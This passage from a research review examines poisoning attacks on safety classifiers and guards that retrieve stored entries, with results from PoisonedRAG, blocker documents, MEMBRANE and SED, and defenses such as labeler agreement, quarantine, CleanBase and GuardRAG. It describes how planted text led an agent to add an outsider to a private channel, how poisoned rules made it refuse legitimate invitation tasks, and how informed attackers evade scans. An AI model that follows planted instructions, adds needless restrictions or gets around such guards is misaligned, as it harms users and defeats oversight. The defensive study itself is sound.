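For new attacks, the best evidence comes from a production system with fixed weights and no knowledge base. Sangfor deployed one version of its guard on March 30, 2026, and by June it had identified 15 kinds of threat it needed to add. Ming and colleagues tested the March version on six of them, and its F1 ranged from 21.6% to 84.1%. It caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, and it blocked 67% of the harmless requests in a test of role-play prompts. An operator who relied on Aegis, a general safety benchmark, would not have noticed the problem, because the guard scored 86.3% on it, close to the 88.5% of a guard almost five times its size.

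Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already slipped past the guard, so the scores don't represent its performance on ordinary traffic. Some of the gaps were probably there from the start. Rewriting harmful requests in classical Chinese is a fairly new attack, but people have long asked for help with gambling. A knowledge base would have the same gaps until somebody added suitable entries.

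Other research on changing traffic relies on simulation. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of how to maintain safety classifiers, left some categories of harm out of the initial training and then added them to the traffic on a fixed schedule. It lists gradual change in live deployment as untested.

Stored embeddings can also become outdated while the text stays correct. Embeddings from different models are not generally comparable, so an operator who updates the embedding model has to recompute every entry's embedding. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a related mismatch. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings of online comments, then added noise to the test embeddings. The classifier's ROC-AUC, a ranking score on which 50% means guessing, fell from 85% to 50%. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%,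 so an operator who monitored confidence alone might have missed the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the change as a rotation of about one degree, but this seems too low for their random noise. Their formula adds a small error to each of roughly 900 coordinates, and together these errors would rotate a typical embedding by about 30 degrees. They also warn that real updates may behave differently. Their experiment is better evidence that such a failure could go unnoticed than that small updates would cause one.

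### Harmless text that changes the verdict

She and colleagues used Wikipedia passages to test Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they prompted to act as guards. None of these five guards searched a knowledge base to reach its verdict. The passages had no safety labels and were not meant as evidence. The setup imitates a question-answering system that puts retrieved documents into the user's message, so a guard checking the message reads them too. The results therefore measure how sensitive the guards are to surrounding text, and don't show how far a classifier would trust labeled examples.

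The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets. For each one, they searched 27.9 million Wikipedia passages with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by shared words, and added the top five to the request. Each guard then judged the request with and without the passages. To test how the guards judge responses, the researchers had eight language models answer the expanded requests, producing 54,179 responses. The guards judged each response twice, once with the original request and once with the expanded one.

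| Effect of adding five passages | Checks on requests | Checks on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

The last figure for responses comes from a sample of 150 flips that the researchers labeled by hand. On requests, the missed-harm rate rose 7.3 percentage points on average.

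A guard that was stable on one task could be unstable on the other. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on requests, at 24%, and about nine in ten of those flips changed a right answer to a wrong one, but it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on responses. gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable guard on requests and the least stable on responses.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When gpt-oss-20b checked responses, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The topic of the passages had only a modest effect. When the guards checked requests, replacing relevant passages with random ones lowered the flip rate for three guards and raised it for two. Retrieving passages by embedding similarity instead of shared words lowered the rates, but many flips remained.

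The wording around the passages may have contributed to the flips. The expanded message also told the model to answer the question using its own knowledge and the documents. She et al. do not report a test with this instruction and no passages, so it is unclear how many flips the passages themselves caused.

The passages mostly pushed verdicts toward "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 harmless requests from two collections designed to provoke false refusals, about 14% of verdicts flipped. Only 33% of those flips were from right to wrong, and most of the others corrected a false refusal. The researchers suggest that guards may associate informative prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complicated, but they did not test either explanation.

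Irrelevant entries may affect a classifier with a knowledge base differently, because the entries are labeled. But Class-RAG scored lower on I2P++ with an ill-matched library than with no examples, which suggests that irrelevant entries can harm such classifiers too.

She and colleagues tried two general remedies, and neither helped much. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on responses. The smaller gpt-oss-20b often reached its token limit while reasoning, and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved passages lowered the flip rate for three of the five on requests and for all five on responses, but on requests it also increased the share of flips from right to wrong for four of the five. A classifier that relies on a knowledge base couldn't use that instruction, because it has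 to read the retrieved entries and decide which are relevant.

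## What can an attacker achieve by inserting entries?

An attacker can choose what to insert and which requests to target, so a few planted entries may do more damage than the same number of accidental errors, which can land anywhere in the knowledge base. Researchers have tested such attacks on only a few guards. In those tests, making a guard refuse harmless requests was much easier than making it let harmful ones through.

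### Who can write entries, and why they would

An insider, such as an employee who can edit the knowledge base directly, is the attacker with the best access. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe insiders as a threat to companies' private document stores, and note that outsiders can reach a store built from public text by editing Wikipedia or publishing web pages. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A guard that collects entries from the web, as GuardrailAgent does, is open to the same kind of tampering.

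User reports give outsiders another way to insert entries. LiSA builds its memory from such reports, so a false one could become a rule. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) lists customer feedback and online reviews among the routes into question-answering systems. Nobody seems to have measured what a campaign of false reports would do to a safety classifier.

Many newer guards store the attacks they detect without human approval. Anyone who can send such a guard a request has some influence over what it stores, even though the guard's own language model writes the entry. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied memory in AI agents generally and identified four channels through which agents write to it. Agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively were easier to exploit, and existing defenses against prompt injection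 (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) did not cover these attacks. Self-updating guards are useful largely because they write quickly and retrieve often, which probably makes them easier to exploit too.

Synthetic data gives an attacker a less direct way to influence entries. Language models wrote the negative documents in RAR and the explanations in Class-RAG, so anyone who could influence the text given to those models could also have influenced the entries.

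Some attackers want a harmful request to get through, while others want the guard to refuse harmless ones. For example, a company might want an assistant to stop answering questions about a rival's products. Enough false refusals could also push an operator to loosen the guard or switch it off.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on question answering similarly. The attacker may want a particular wrong answer to a chosen question, a refusal to answer a chosen question, or a refusal whenever a question contains a certain word or phrase. A safety classifier gives only two verdicts, so the last two goals amount to false refusals, and an attacker with the first goal would usually want a harmful request labelled "safe".

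### Retrieval and influence

A planted entry can change a verdict only if the system retrieves it and the classifier then follows it. For a request x and a planted entry e, the probability of success is therefore a product:

P(e changes the verdict) = P(e is in D(x)) × P(the verdict changes, given that e is in D(x)),

where D(x) is again the set of k retrieved entries. If the system retrieves an entry for half of the requests it targets, and the entry changes the verdict in a fifth of those cases, the attack succeeds 10% of the time.

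Zou and colleagues derived these two conditions for question answering and called them the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In a safety classifier, an entry that meets both is a misleading neighbour made on purpose. Whether an entry meets the first condition depends on the embedding model and the other entries nearby, and whether it meets the second depends on how closely the classifier follows what it retrieves.

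*Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) measured the two factors separately. In one kind of attack on a question-answering system, the planted document was retrieved for 95% of questions. When it was retrieved, Qwen2.5-7B gave the attacker's answer 68.4% of the time, for an overall success rate of 65%. At the same retrieval rate, a version of the model trained to reason step by step gave that answer only 33.7% of the time, which cut overall success to 32%.

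An outsider who can't write to the store directly must first get the system to store the entry, which adds a third probability to the product. An entry written for one request usually doesn't affect others, so an attacker who wants to raise the overall false refusal rate needs either many entries or one that applies broadly.

### What attacks on question answering have shown

Most of the evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using retrieved documents. Zou and colleagues published the first attack that planted false knowledge in such a system. Their attacker could not read the store or query the language model, but could add five texts for each targeted question. In a store of 2,681,468 clean texts, these additions produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions.

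The size of the store offered little protection because the language model saw only the few texts closest to the question. But the test favored the attacker. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that the system retrieved five texts per question, so the five planted ones could fill the whole context. Class-RAG's reversed-library test had the same limitation.

Shafran and colleagues allowed their attacker only one document per question, designed to make the system refuse to answer. They call these planted texts blocker documents. They tested six open language models, two embedding models and two document collections. The blocker was among the five retrieved documents more than 97% of the time, alongside four genuine ones. Depending on the setup, it stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had answered before. Retrieval hardly varied, so most of that range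 came from differences in how strongly the blocker influenced the model. No blocker was retrieved for any other question in the test.

Some blockers were designed to make the model refuse on safety grounds. Models that scored higher on a safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable to blockers in general. Shafran and colleagues suggest that models score higher partly because they are reluctant to answer, and the attack exploits that reluctance. A safety classifier learns a similar caution about harmful content, so it could have the same weakness, but the experiment did not include one.

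These results are also dated. Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another. In small tests on three commercial models from 2024, blockers made for each model stopped only one to three answers out of ten.

Zhang and colleagues later compared 13 attacks and found that their success depended heavily on what else was in the store. On the Natural Questions dataset, three attacks meant to cause refusals succeeded 59% to 87% of the time, but only 1% to 5% of the time after the researchers added more correct texts for each question. Most of the planted texts no longer appeared in the search results, and the score for retrieving them fell from 0.75–0.83 to 0.06–0.25. The extra texts were less effective against one attack that planted a false answer, whose success rate fell only from 88% to 50%.

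For the same reason, a knowledge base with many correct entries on a subject should be harder to poison. But the entries would need to be varied, because Lu and colleagues found that near-copies lowered CaseLaw's accuracy even without an attack.

Korn's experiment shows how much the second factor can vary with the system's design. Korn planted one document for each of 921 questions and tested four systems, all built on GPT-5-mini. The attack succeeded 81.9% of the time in the simplest system, which gives the model ten retrieved documents in a single prompt, and 24.4% of the time in a system where the model uses code to examine and cross-check a larger body of text. Korn also compared the attack with a plainly written false document. In three of the four systems, the attack did better mostly because its wording was more persuasive once retrieved, not because it was easier to retrieve.

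Persuasive wording could matter for safety classifiers whose entries contain more than a label. Class-RAG's entries, for example, include explanations, but nobody has tested whether a convincing explanation makes the classifier more likely to follow a wrong label.

Korn's results also show a drawback of some defenses. One of the four systems, which had separate copies of the model debate the documents, gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even when nothing had been planted. Korn's version differed from the original design, which may partly explain this. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared RAG systems with and without poison, and with and without a defense. They found that defenses prevented some attacks but could also introduce the attacker's answer where it had not appeared before. A low attack success rate can hide both the unanswered questions and the attacker's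 answers that a defense introduces.

### A direct test on a guard: MEMBRANE

In the most direct test on a guard, Choi and colleagues poisoned their own system, MEMBRANE, which uses a general language model, Qwen3-8B, as the guard. Each entry describes a way of attacking, such as using a respectable pretext, and lists when the guard should block a request and when it should allow a similar one. For example, an entry that came from a request about ivory trafficking lists questions about watching wildlife legally as ones to allow.

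For each request, MEMBRANE retrieves the 15 most similar entries. A language model then drops those that clearly don't apply, and the guard reads the rest before it decides. The filter is designed to keep entries whose relevance is unclear, and if it would remove all 15, the guard still receives the two most similar.

When Choi and colleagues removed the part of the system that learns from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the false refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 3.5% to 15.3%. HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests, to which they had added harmless counterparts.

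In the poisoning test, MEMBRANE first learned from 80 clean interactions. The simulated attacker could reach the memory only through the system's feedback loop, so MEMBRANE's own model wrote the poisoned entries. To make the test harder, the guard's normal operation was suppressed while the poisoned entries were being added. Some attacks presented harmless requests as unsafe, and others presented harmful requests as safe.

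| Poison | Share poisoned | Missed-harm rate | False refusal rate | Retrieval rate of poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests shown as unsafe | 0% | not reported | 10.8% | – |
| Harmless requests shown as unsafe | 10% | not reported | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Harmless requests shown as unsafe | 20% | not reported | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| Harmful requests shown as safe | 0% | 2.1% | 5.0% | – |
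| Harmful requests shown as safe | 10% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Harmful requests shown as safe | 20% | 2.5% | 9.2% | 5.6% |

At 10% poison, neither kind of error became more common. At 20%, the entries meant to cause false refusals raised them from 10.8% to 15.4%. The entries meant to let harm through had almost no effect on missed harm, but false refusals rose from 5.0% to 9.2%, the opposite of what the attacker would want. The two series started from different false refusal rates, so each is best compared only with its own baseline.

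Part of the explanation is that MEMBRANE seldom retrieved poisoned entries. Its relevance check then removed 33% to 40% of those it did retrieve. Even at the higher level of poisoning, poisoned entries were retrieved and kept less than 5% of the time.

Choi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could write directly to the store, bypassing the model that composes entries and the checks on its output. False refusals reached 32.1%, about three times the clean rate, but missed harm still did not rise.

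MEMBRANE can limit poisoning by giving less weight to entries from unvetted sources. When it ranks entries, it multiplies each one's similarity to the request by a weight, which is normally 1. Giving unvetted entries a weight of 0.1 brought the false refusal rate back to 10.8%, the same as with no poison. A planted entry with a similarity of 0.9 then scores only 0.09, so almost any vetted entry on the subject will rank above it. This makes planted entries less likely to be retrieved, but the guard is no less likely to follow one that gets through.

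Down-weighting unvetted entries works only if the system can tell which ones they are. An insider who can write entries might also be able to change their weights or forge their origin. Down-weighting would also suppress an honest entry that an operator added in a hurry during an attack, at least until somebody vetted it.

A similar idea has worked in the memory of AI agents. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a system that ties an entry's authority to its source instead of judging its content. With GPT-5.6-terra, the system stored the planted memory in 38.0% of attacks, but the memory reached the context for the targeted request in only 1.1%, compared with 30.2% without the defense. With the older GPT-4o-mini, this retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 2.8%. With the defense, 2.6% of attacks on GPT-5.6-terra and 6.2% on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded. Both figures are higher than the retrieval rates,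 so some attacks must have succeeded without the planted memory being retrieved.

Forging authority was also hard in that system. When the researchers paired users' genuine requests to remember something with planted text, the text gained the user's authority in none of 498 cases. Choi and colleagues have not published a comparable test of forged provenance in MEMBRANE.

### How much the MEMBRANE result can support

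Choi and colleagues evaluated their own system on a single English benchmark. They also excluded attackers who know the guard's prompt and could tailor entries to it. A determined attacker, particularly an insider, may therefore do better than these figures suggest.

In MEMBRANE's poisoning test, missed harm rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. If the test used 240 prompts, that is an increase of one prompt, from five to six. Every error rate in the test matches a whole number out of 240. MEMBRANE's main tests on HarmBench used 320 harmful and 320 harmless prompts, but the poisoning results don't fit a single run of that size, since 2.1% of 320 is 6.7 prompts.

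A difference of one prompt is too small to show whether the poison weakened the guard, because the true rate could have risen by about three percentage points without contradicting the result. Through the feedback loop, false refusals would rise from 26 prompts to 37, which suggests an effect but could be partly due to chance. With direct access they would rise to 77, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

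Another limitation is that the poisoned entries don't seem to have been aimed at the test prompts. MEMBRANE retrieved them at a rate of at most 7.5%, while the blocker documents aimed at specific questions were retrieved more than 97% of the time. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular harmful request can write an entry to match it, and this could succeed while barely changing the average missed-harm rate.

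The harmless prompts were also fairly easy to recognize as harmless. Three of the researchers rated 100 of them from 1 to 5 for how harmful they looked, and the average was 1.23. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, MEMBRANE refused 33.5% even without poisoning. Poison might have a larger effect on borderline requests like these, where the guard has less evidence to judge by.

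### One attack that produced an overbroad rule

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) tests a different system, SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which learns from attacks on an AI agent. A judge model reviews what the agent did. If it classifies the behavior as harmful, another model writes a security rule and stores it for later tasks. The agent applies the retrieved rules itself, without a separate safety classifier, but SED depends on stored entries in much the same way as a classifier that retrieves examples.

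The attacker in this experiment had no access to the memory and could only place text where the agent would read it. The agent, a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where the planted text led it to add an outsider to a private channel. SED's judge correctly classified this as harmful, but SED then generated rules that also prohibited ordinary requests to add or invite people.

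With clean memory, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks across ten runs. After one poisoned episode in each run, it completed only 18. It still completed every unrelated task, and the original attack failed all 60 times the researchers retried it. An operator who monitored only successful attacks would have thought the defense was working and missed the drop in legitimate tasks completed.

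In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36% in the first, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But every poisoned run in both batches lost at least one task. Additional poisoned episodes did not make the rule broader. As harmless interactions accumulated, the success rate recovered to 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule.

One bad entry could do this much because it was a general rule, which can affect everyone who asks for the same kind of action. A blocker document affects only the question it was written for. MEMBRANE's entries are also general, because each describes a method of attack instead of a topic. That helps the guard recognize new versions of an attack, but it could also let a bad entry affect more requests.

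Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of corrupting SED more directly, including crowding a useful rule out of the search results and misleading the judge with false evidence of harm. None worked. In one test the judge wasn't misled in any of ten cases, which is encouraging, but ten cases are too few to establish that such attacks rarely succeed.

The successful attack also depended on the agent first following the planted instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the instructions in the tests, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. gpt-oss-120b did not resist them, and its success rate fell to 44% on the two tasks it could otherwise do reliably, though the effect varied more than with Nemotron.

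SED can also write bad rules without an attack. Its judge sometimes labeled legitimate behavior as harmful, for example when the agent added an internal colleague. These mistakes could produce an overly strict rule, which would look much like one an attacker had provoked. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

Their experiments also independently support MEMBRANE's paired entries. When they gave SED's rule writer a matching harmless example along with the attack, the success rate on legitimate tasks rose from 52% to 82%.

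### Why planted entries mostly cause refusals

MEMBRANE and SED became stricter when poisoned, and neither clearly became more permissive. Class-RAG showed a similar asymmetry when Chen and colleagues reversed its library. The three systems differ considerably, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one design.

Chen and colleagues attribute the Class-RAG result to the safety training of the underlying language model, and this explanation may apply to all three. Such training may make a model unlikely to reject an entry that labels a harmless request dangerous, since caution about an unfamiliar danger is often reasonable. The design of the stores may also contribute. SED writes rules only after harmful episodes, so even a well-made entry adds a restriction.

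Neither explanation would apply to a classifier that decides by a simple vote. In CaseLaw, a planted case labeled "safe" counts as much as one labeled "unsafe", and no language model compares the labels with what it learned in training. In RAR, an attacker could add enough harmless documents to crowd out the flagged ones. An attacker trying to get harmful requests through would probably succeed more often against these designs, though nobody has published an experiment testing this.

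Wikipedia passages mostly pushed the guards in She and colleagues' study toward "safe", so even language models with safety training don't all tend toward refusal.

### Does retraining avoid the problem?

An operator who switches to a guard with fixed weights to avoid poisoned entries can still let bad data in when retraining it on new attacks. Ming and colleagues find new training material for Sangfor's guard in live traffic, which outsiders can send, and require only minimal human confirmation. Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that attackers can poison classifiers that operators retrain on newly seen attacks.

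Choi and colleagues compared fine-tuning a guard with storing entries for it to retrieve, though without poisoned data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the model MEMBRANE uses as its guard, on the interactions that MEMBRANE had stored as entries. They then tested both guards on HarmBench with a kind of attack absent from the training material. MEMBRANE could keep adding entries during the test, while the fine-tuned guard was not updated.

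| | MEMBRANE | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-harm rate, unfamiliar attacks | 12.7% | 0.9% |
| False refusal rate, same test | 3.6% to 5.4% | 17.5% to 20.4% |
| False refusal rate, XSTest | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| False refusal rate, OR-Bench-Hard | 33.5% | 94.1% |

The last two rows come from separate collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and MEMBRANE's memory was also held fixed for those tests. Fine-tuning caught far more of the unfamiliar attacks but also refused many more harmless requests. Choi and colleagues conclude that a small amount of training data shifted the guard's decision boundary everywhere, while a stored entry affects only the requests that retrieve it.

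The same difference should apply to bad data. A planted entry would normally affect verdicts only on requests that resemble it, while a poisoned training example could alter verdicts on requests with no obvious connection to it. This is an inference from how the systems work, since Choi and colleagues did not poison the fine-tuned guard. SED also shows that a planted entry can affect many requests if it is a general rule.

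Retraining gives operators more time to catch a problem because they can test the new version before releasing it, whereas MEMBRANE uses a new entry as soon as it is written. But once someone finds a bad entry, the operator can delete it immediately. Undoing a bad training example means going back to an earlier version of the guard or retraining it.

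## How can bad entries be kept out or removed?

An operator can check for bad entries before adding new material to the knowledge base, while condensing or scanning the whole collection, and whenever the policy changes. Few researchers have tested such checks on a safety classifier. Some describe a check without measuring what it catches, and the best-tested scanning methods come from research on question answering.

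### Requiring labelers to agree

Guo and colleagues' classifier at Apple keeps gaining entries after deployment. Users report requests that worry them, and staff review requests that the system has flagged. People and grader models (language models that judge requests) then label each one. If a request has n labels, the system stores it with the label y only if this function equals 1:

Conf = 1[every label equals y] × 1[n ≥ k]

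Each bracketed term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, and k is the minimum number of labels. A request is therefore admitted only if it has at least k labels and all of them are identical, so one dissenting label keeps it out even if nine others agree. Guo and colleagues offer this as a representative rule and do not specify k.

Suppose three labelers each make a mistake on 10% of requests, independently of one another. All three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time (0.1³). The system then accepts 73% of requests, and about 0.14% of those have the wrong label. The same calculation for other numbers of labelers gives:

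| Labelers who must agree | Requests accepted | Accepted requests with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.002% |

These low error rates depend on the labelers being independent. Suppose all three misread an unclear passage in the policy and so mislabel the same 5% of requests, while their other mistakes are independent. If each labeler is still wrong 10% of the time overall, 5.8% of the accepted requests now have the wrong label, more than 40 times as many as before. Adding labelers doesn't help, because they would misread the same passage. Grader models built on the same language model probably share mistakes too.

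The rule also gives little protection if one party controls several of the labels. An attacker who controls one of the three labels gets a wrong label accepted only when both honest labelers make the same mistake, which happens 1% of the time. The rate rises to 10% with two labels and 100% with all three. An outsider might control several labels by reporting a request from several accounts, if the operator counts each account as a separate labeler. Even one dishonest labeler can keep out every entry they are asked to label by always dissenting.

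Honest, accurate labelers can still approve an entry that misleads the classifier when retrieved, because the entry's label is correct. For example, an attacker could submit a harmful request worded to resemble harmless ones, and the labelers would correctly label it "unsafe".

Apple apparently doesn't apply the agreement rule to some of its entries. Guo and colleagues have a language model write new requests to cover threats that have not yet appeared in traffic. The prompt specifies a label and the model writes a request to fit it, so a request that doesn't fit the label is mislabeled. The researchers don't describe checking these entries before adding them to the knowledge base.

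Entries imported from existing datasets need checking too. *Protect* (2025), which presents a set of safety classifiers for companies, describes relabeling their training data with a "teacher" model. The teacher changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly on items wrongly marked as failing a safety check. The teacher also makes mistakes, but even if only half of its changes were right, about one in ten of the original labels was wrong. An operator who copied such a dataset into a knowledge base would probably see more false refusals.

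### Holding new entries back

An operator can also put new entries in quarantine, a separate store that the classifier does not search. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a guard that does this. The guard compares the protected model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a request) with those stored from past attacks and harmless requests. Two agents running on GPT-4o mini then check the result. One drafts a response, and the other judges whether answering or refusing was right.

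After each decision, the new sample goes into short-term memory, which the guard does not search. Only samples that the guard identifies as new attacks or as "high-quality" move into long-term memory, where they can affect later verdicts. Leng and colleagues do not define "high-quality". In their tests, detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when the memory could grow and stayed flat when it could not. They did not test the guard without this quarantine, so how much the quarantine contributes is unknown.

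The main weakness is that the guard supplies its own labels. Keeping an entry in short-term memory does not correct a wrong label unless something else checks it. When the guard protected Llama 2 7B, it caught only 19% of attacks translated into Zulu. The guard also stores requests it considers harmless, so some missed attacks could become examples of harmless requests and make similar attacks harder to catch.

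A human reviewer would also have trouble checking this memory because it holds hidden states paired with simulated responses, not the requests themselves. Another model would produce different hidden states, so an operator who replaced the protected model would need a separate copy of the requests to rebuild the memory.

Quarantine is more useful when it gives an independent reviewer time to check an entry. But it also delays correct entries, which can't protect anyone from a fast-moving attack until they are released.

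An operator could use that time to test what the entry does. Lu and colleagues run such a test to set the similarity threshold for each case in CaseLaw. Before admitting a case, they try several thresholds on posts with known labels and choose the one that best balances the additional violating posts caught against the harmless posts wrongly flagged. A case with the wrong label would probably do badly at every threshold, so an operator could use the same test to reject it, though Lu and colleagues do not describe doing so.

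### Condensing the collection

A smaller knowledge base is easier to check by hand. For Class-RAG, Chen and colleagues cluster the prompts and keep only the central one from each cluster, which removes most near-copies, including those of a mislabeled prompt.

Clustering can also make an isolated error more prominent. Chen and colleagues clustered safe and unsafe prompts separately, so a harmless prompt mislabeled "unsafe" would sit among prompts that mostly look different from it, and K-means may give it a cluster of its own. CoPro has roughly 60 training prompts for each combination of concept and label, so one stray prompt is less than 2% of its group. If it becomes the center of one of the seven clusters, it makes up 14% of the entries that represent the group.

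For their second library, built from I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, Chen and colleagues discarded clusters with fewer than two examples. This rule removes isolated errors, but also correct examples of rare harms, because both can be single prompts with no close neighbors. The researchers set the number of clusters to 1,000 and ended up with 991 safe entries and 700 unsafe ones. If they used 1,000 clusters for each label, as their description suggests, the rule removed nine safe prompts and 300 unsafe ones. They do not report how many of these were errors. If most were correct, the library lost its only examples of some unusual harmful requests.

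Condensing the knowledge base also reduces accuracy. Halving the 1,691 added entries lowered Class-RAG's average AUPRC on I2P++ from 0.677 to 0.577. The next two halvings lowered it to 0.554 and then 0.501, a smaller combined drop than the first.

The choice of entries may matter more than their number. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that a memory of 50 examples outperformed an ordinary memory seven times as large on HoliSafe, a safety benchmark that combines images and text. The 50 examples were selected by disagreement, which is a sign that an example lies near a difficult boundary in the policy. The comparison used a version of HoliSafe enriched with failures, which probably favored the memory of difficult cases.

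Agreement rules tend to reject such cases. In the example with three labelers, the system rejects 27% of requests because the labelers disagree, although the majority label is correct for about 90% of those requests. Sending them to a senior reviewer would be better than discarding them.

### Scanning for planted groups

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, scan a document collection for planted texts before a question-answering system uses it. Attackers often plant several documents for the same question, and those documents tend to resemble one another more than genuine documents do. CleanBase finds such groups in three steps:

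1. It links each document to the ten others with the most similar embeddings.
2. It takes a sample of the links, calculates the mean similarity μ and the standard deviation σ, and deletes every link whose similarity is not above μ + 2.5σ.
3. It looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that all link to one another, and removes every document in them.

Without the second step, CleanBase flagged more than 99% of the genuine documents in the two collections where Jin and colleagues tested it this way.

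On the HotpotQA dataset, the scan reduced the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 97% to 6%. The table gives averages over six datasets for two versions of that attack and for variants that Jin and colleagues altered to evade the scan.

| Attack | Planted documents missed | Success without CleanBase | Success with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, attacker cannot see the retriever | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
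| PoisonedRAG, attacker can see the retriever | 34.2% | 58.3% | 29.5% |
| Evasive version, attacker knows the general method | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Evasive version, attacker knows every detail | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

An attacker who knows every detail of the scan can evade it almost completely. Jin and colleagues point out that evading the scan also made the attacks less successful, but the best-informed attacker still succeeded more than a third of the time.

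An attacker can also evade CleanBase by planting only one or two documents, too few to form the clique of three required for detection. On a collection of financial texts, reducing the planted documents from five to two lowered the attack's success rate only from 42% to 29%, and scanning with CleanBase then made no difference.

The scan's effectiveness also depends on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 9.6% of the planted documents with its default model and 92.6% with another.

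CleanBase wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine documents on average. On HotpotQA the rate was 4%, or about 209,000 of 5.2 million documents. Answers to ordinary questions hardly changed, because other documents contained much of the same information. Jin and colleagues also wrote questions about documents that at least one of the scanners they compared had wrongly flagged. With CleanBase, the system retrieved the right document for 85.0% of these questions, down from 93.8%. On SciFact, a much smaller collection of scientific texts, the figure fell from 100% to 78.3%.

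Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, instead look for suspicious groups among the documents that the system retrieves for each question. GuardRAG fetches ten documents where the ordinary system would fetch five, and drops near-copies, keeping the one that ranks higher. It then sorts the rest into clusters, using a distance threshold that it recalculates for each question. Every cluster with at least three documents gets a suspicion score:

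suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × 1/(spread + ε)

The spread is the average distance from a cluster's documents to its center, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring cluster, which will be relevant, large and tightly packed.

With five planted documents per question on HotpotQA and Llama 2 13B writing the answers, GuardRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 6% and raised accuracy from 30% to 88%. Much of the accuracy came from retrieving extra documents, because removing the bad ones leaves too little information to answer the question unless the system has retrieved enough good ones. In a test with three planted documents, the full method reached 86% accuracy, while clustering only the usual five documents reached 60%.

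Like CleanBase, GuardRAG works less well against an attacker who knows about it. When Jiao and colleagues used GuardRAG's feedback to choose planted documents that were less alike, the attack succeeded 23% of the time. They also warn that one or two planted documents may not form a recognizable cluster.

GuardRAG can also remove genuine documents when they agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct documents to a collection that contained no poison, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the genuine documents it retrieved, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Exact or nearly exact copies caused no such drop, because GuardRAG removed the extras before it looked for clusters.

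### Do these scans suit labeled requests?

Neither team tested its method on a safety classifier, where there is good reason to expect problems. A tight group of similar texts is unusual enough to be suspicious in a collection of factual documents, but in a store of past requests it may be the record of a real attack. People share jailbreaks and reuse them with small changes, so a knowledge base updated from user traffic will collect many versions of the same one.

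GuardRAG could then remove the most useful evidence. If a new request is another version of a known jailbreak, the past versions are relevant to it, numerous and tightly clustered. These traits make them good evidence, but would also give them a high suspicion score. If GuardRAG removed them, the classifier would be left with entries that resemble the request less.

CleanBase's threshold could fail in two ways. If only a few groups of requests are near-copies, the links within those groups stand out and the scan removes the requests, whether or not they are genuine. If near-copies are common throughout the store, no links stand out. For example, if the links have a mean similarity of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.85 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 1.05. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so CleanBase would delete every link and flag nothing.

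Both methods also ignore labels, which factual documents don't have. Two nearly identical requests can correctly have opposite labels, as with Yang's command for retrieving stored passwords. A classifier needs both entries, but GuardRAG would treat them as copies and keep only the higher-ranked one, whose label could then decide the verdict.

A wrongly removed entry may be harder to replace in a safety classifier's knowledge base than in Wikipedia, where several articles often contain the same fact. The knowledge base may hold only one example of a rare harm, so removing 2% of its entries could leave some harms with no example.

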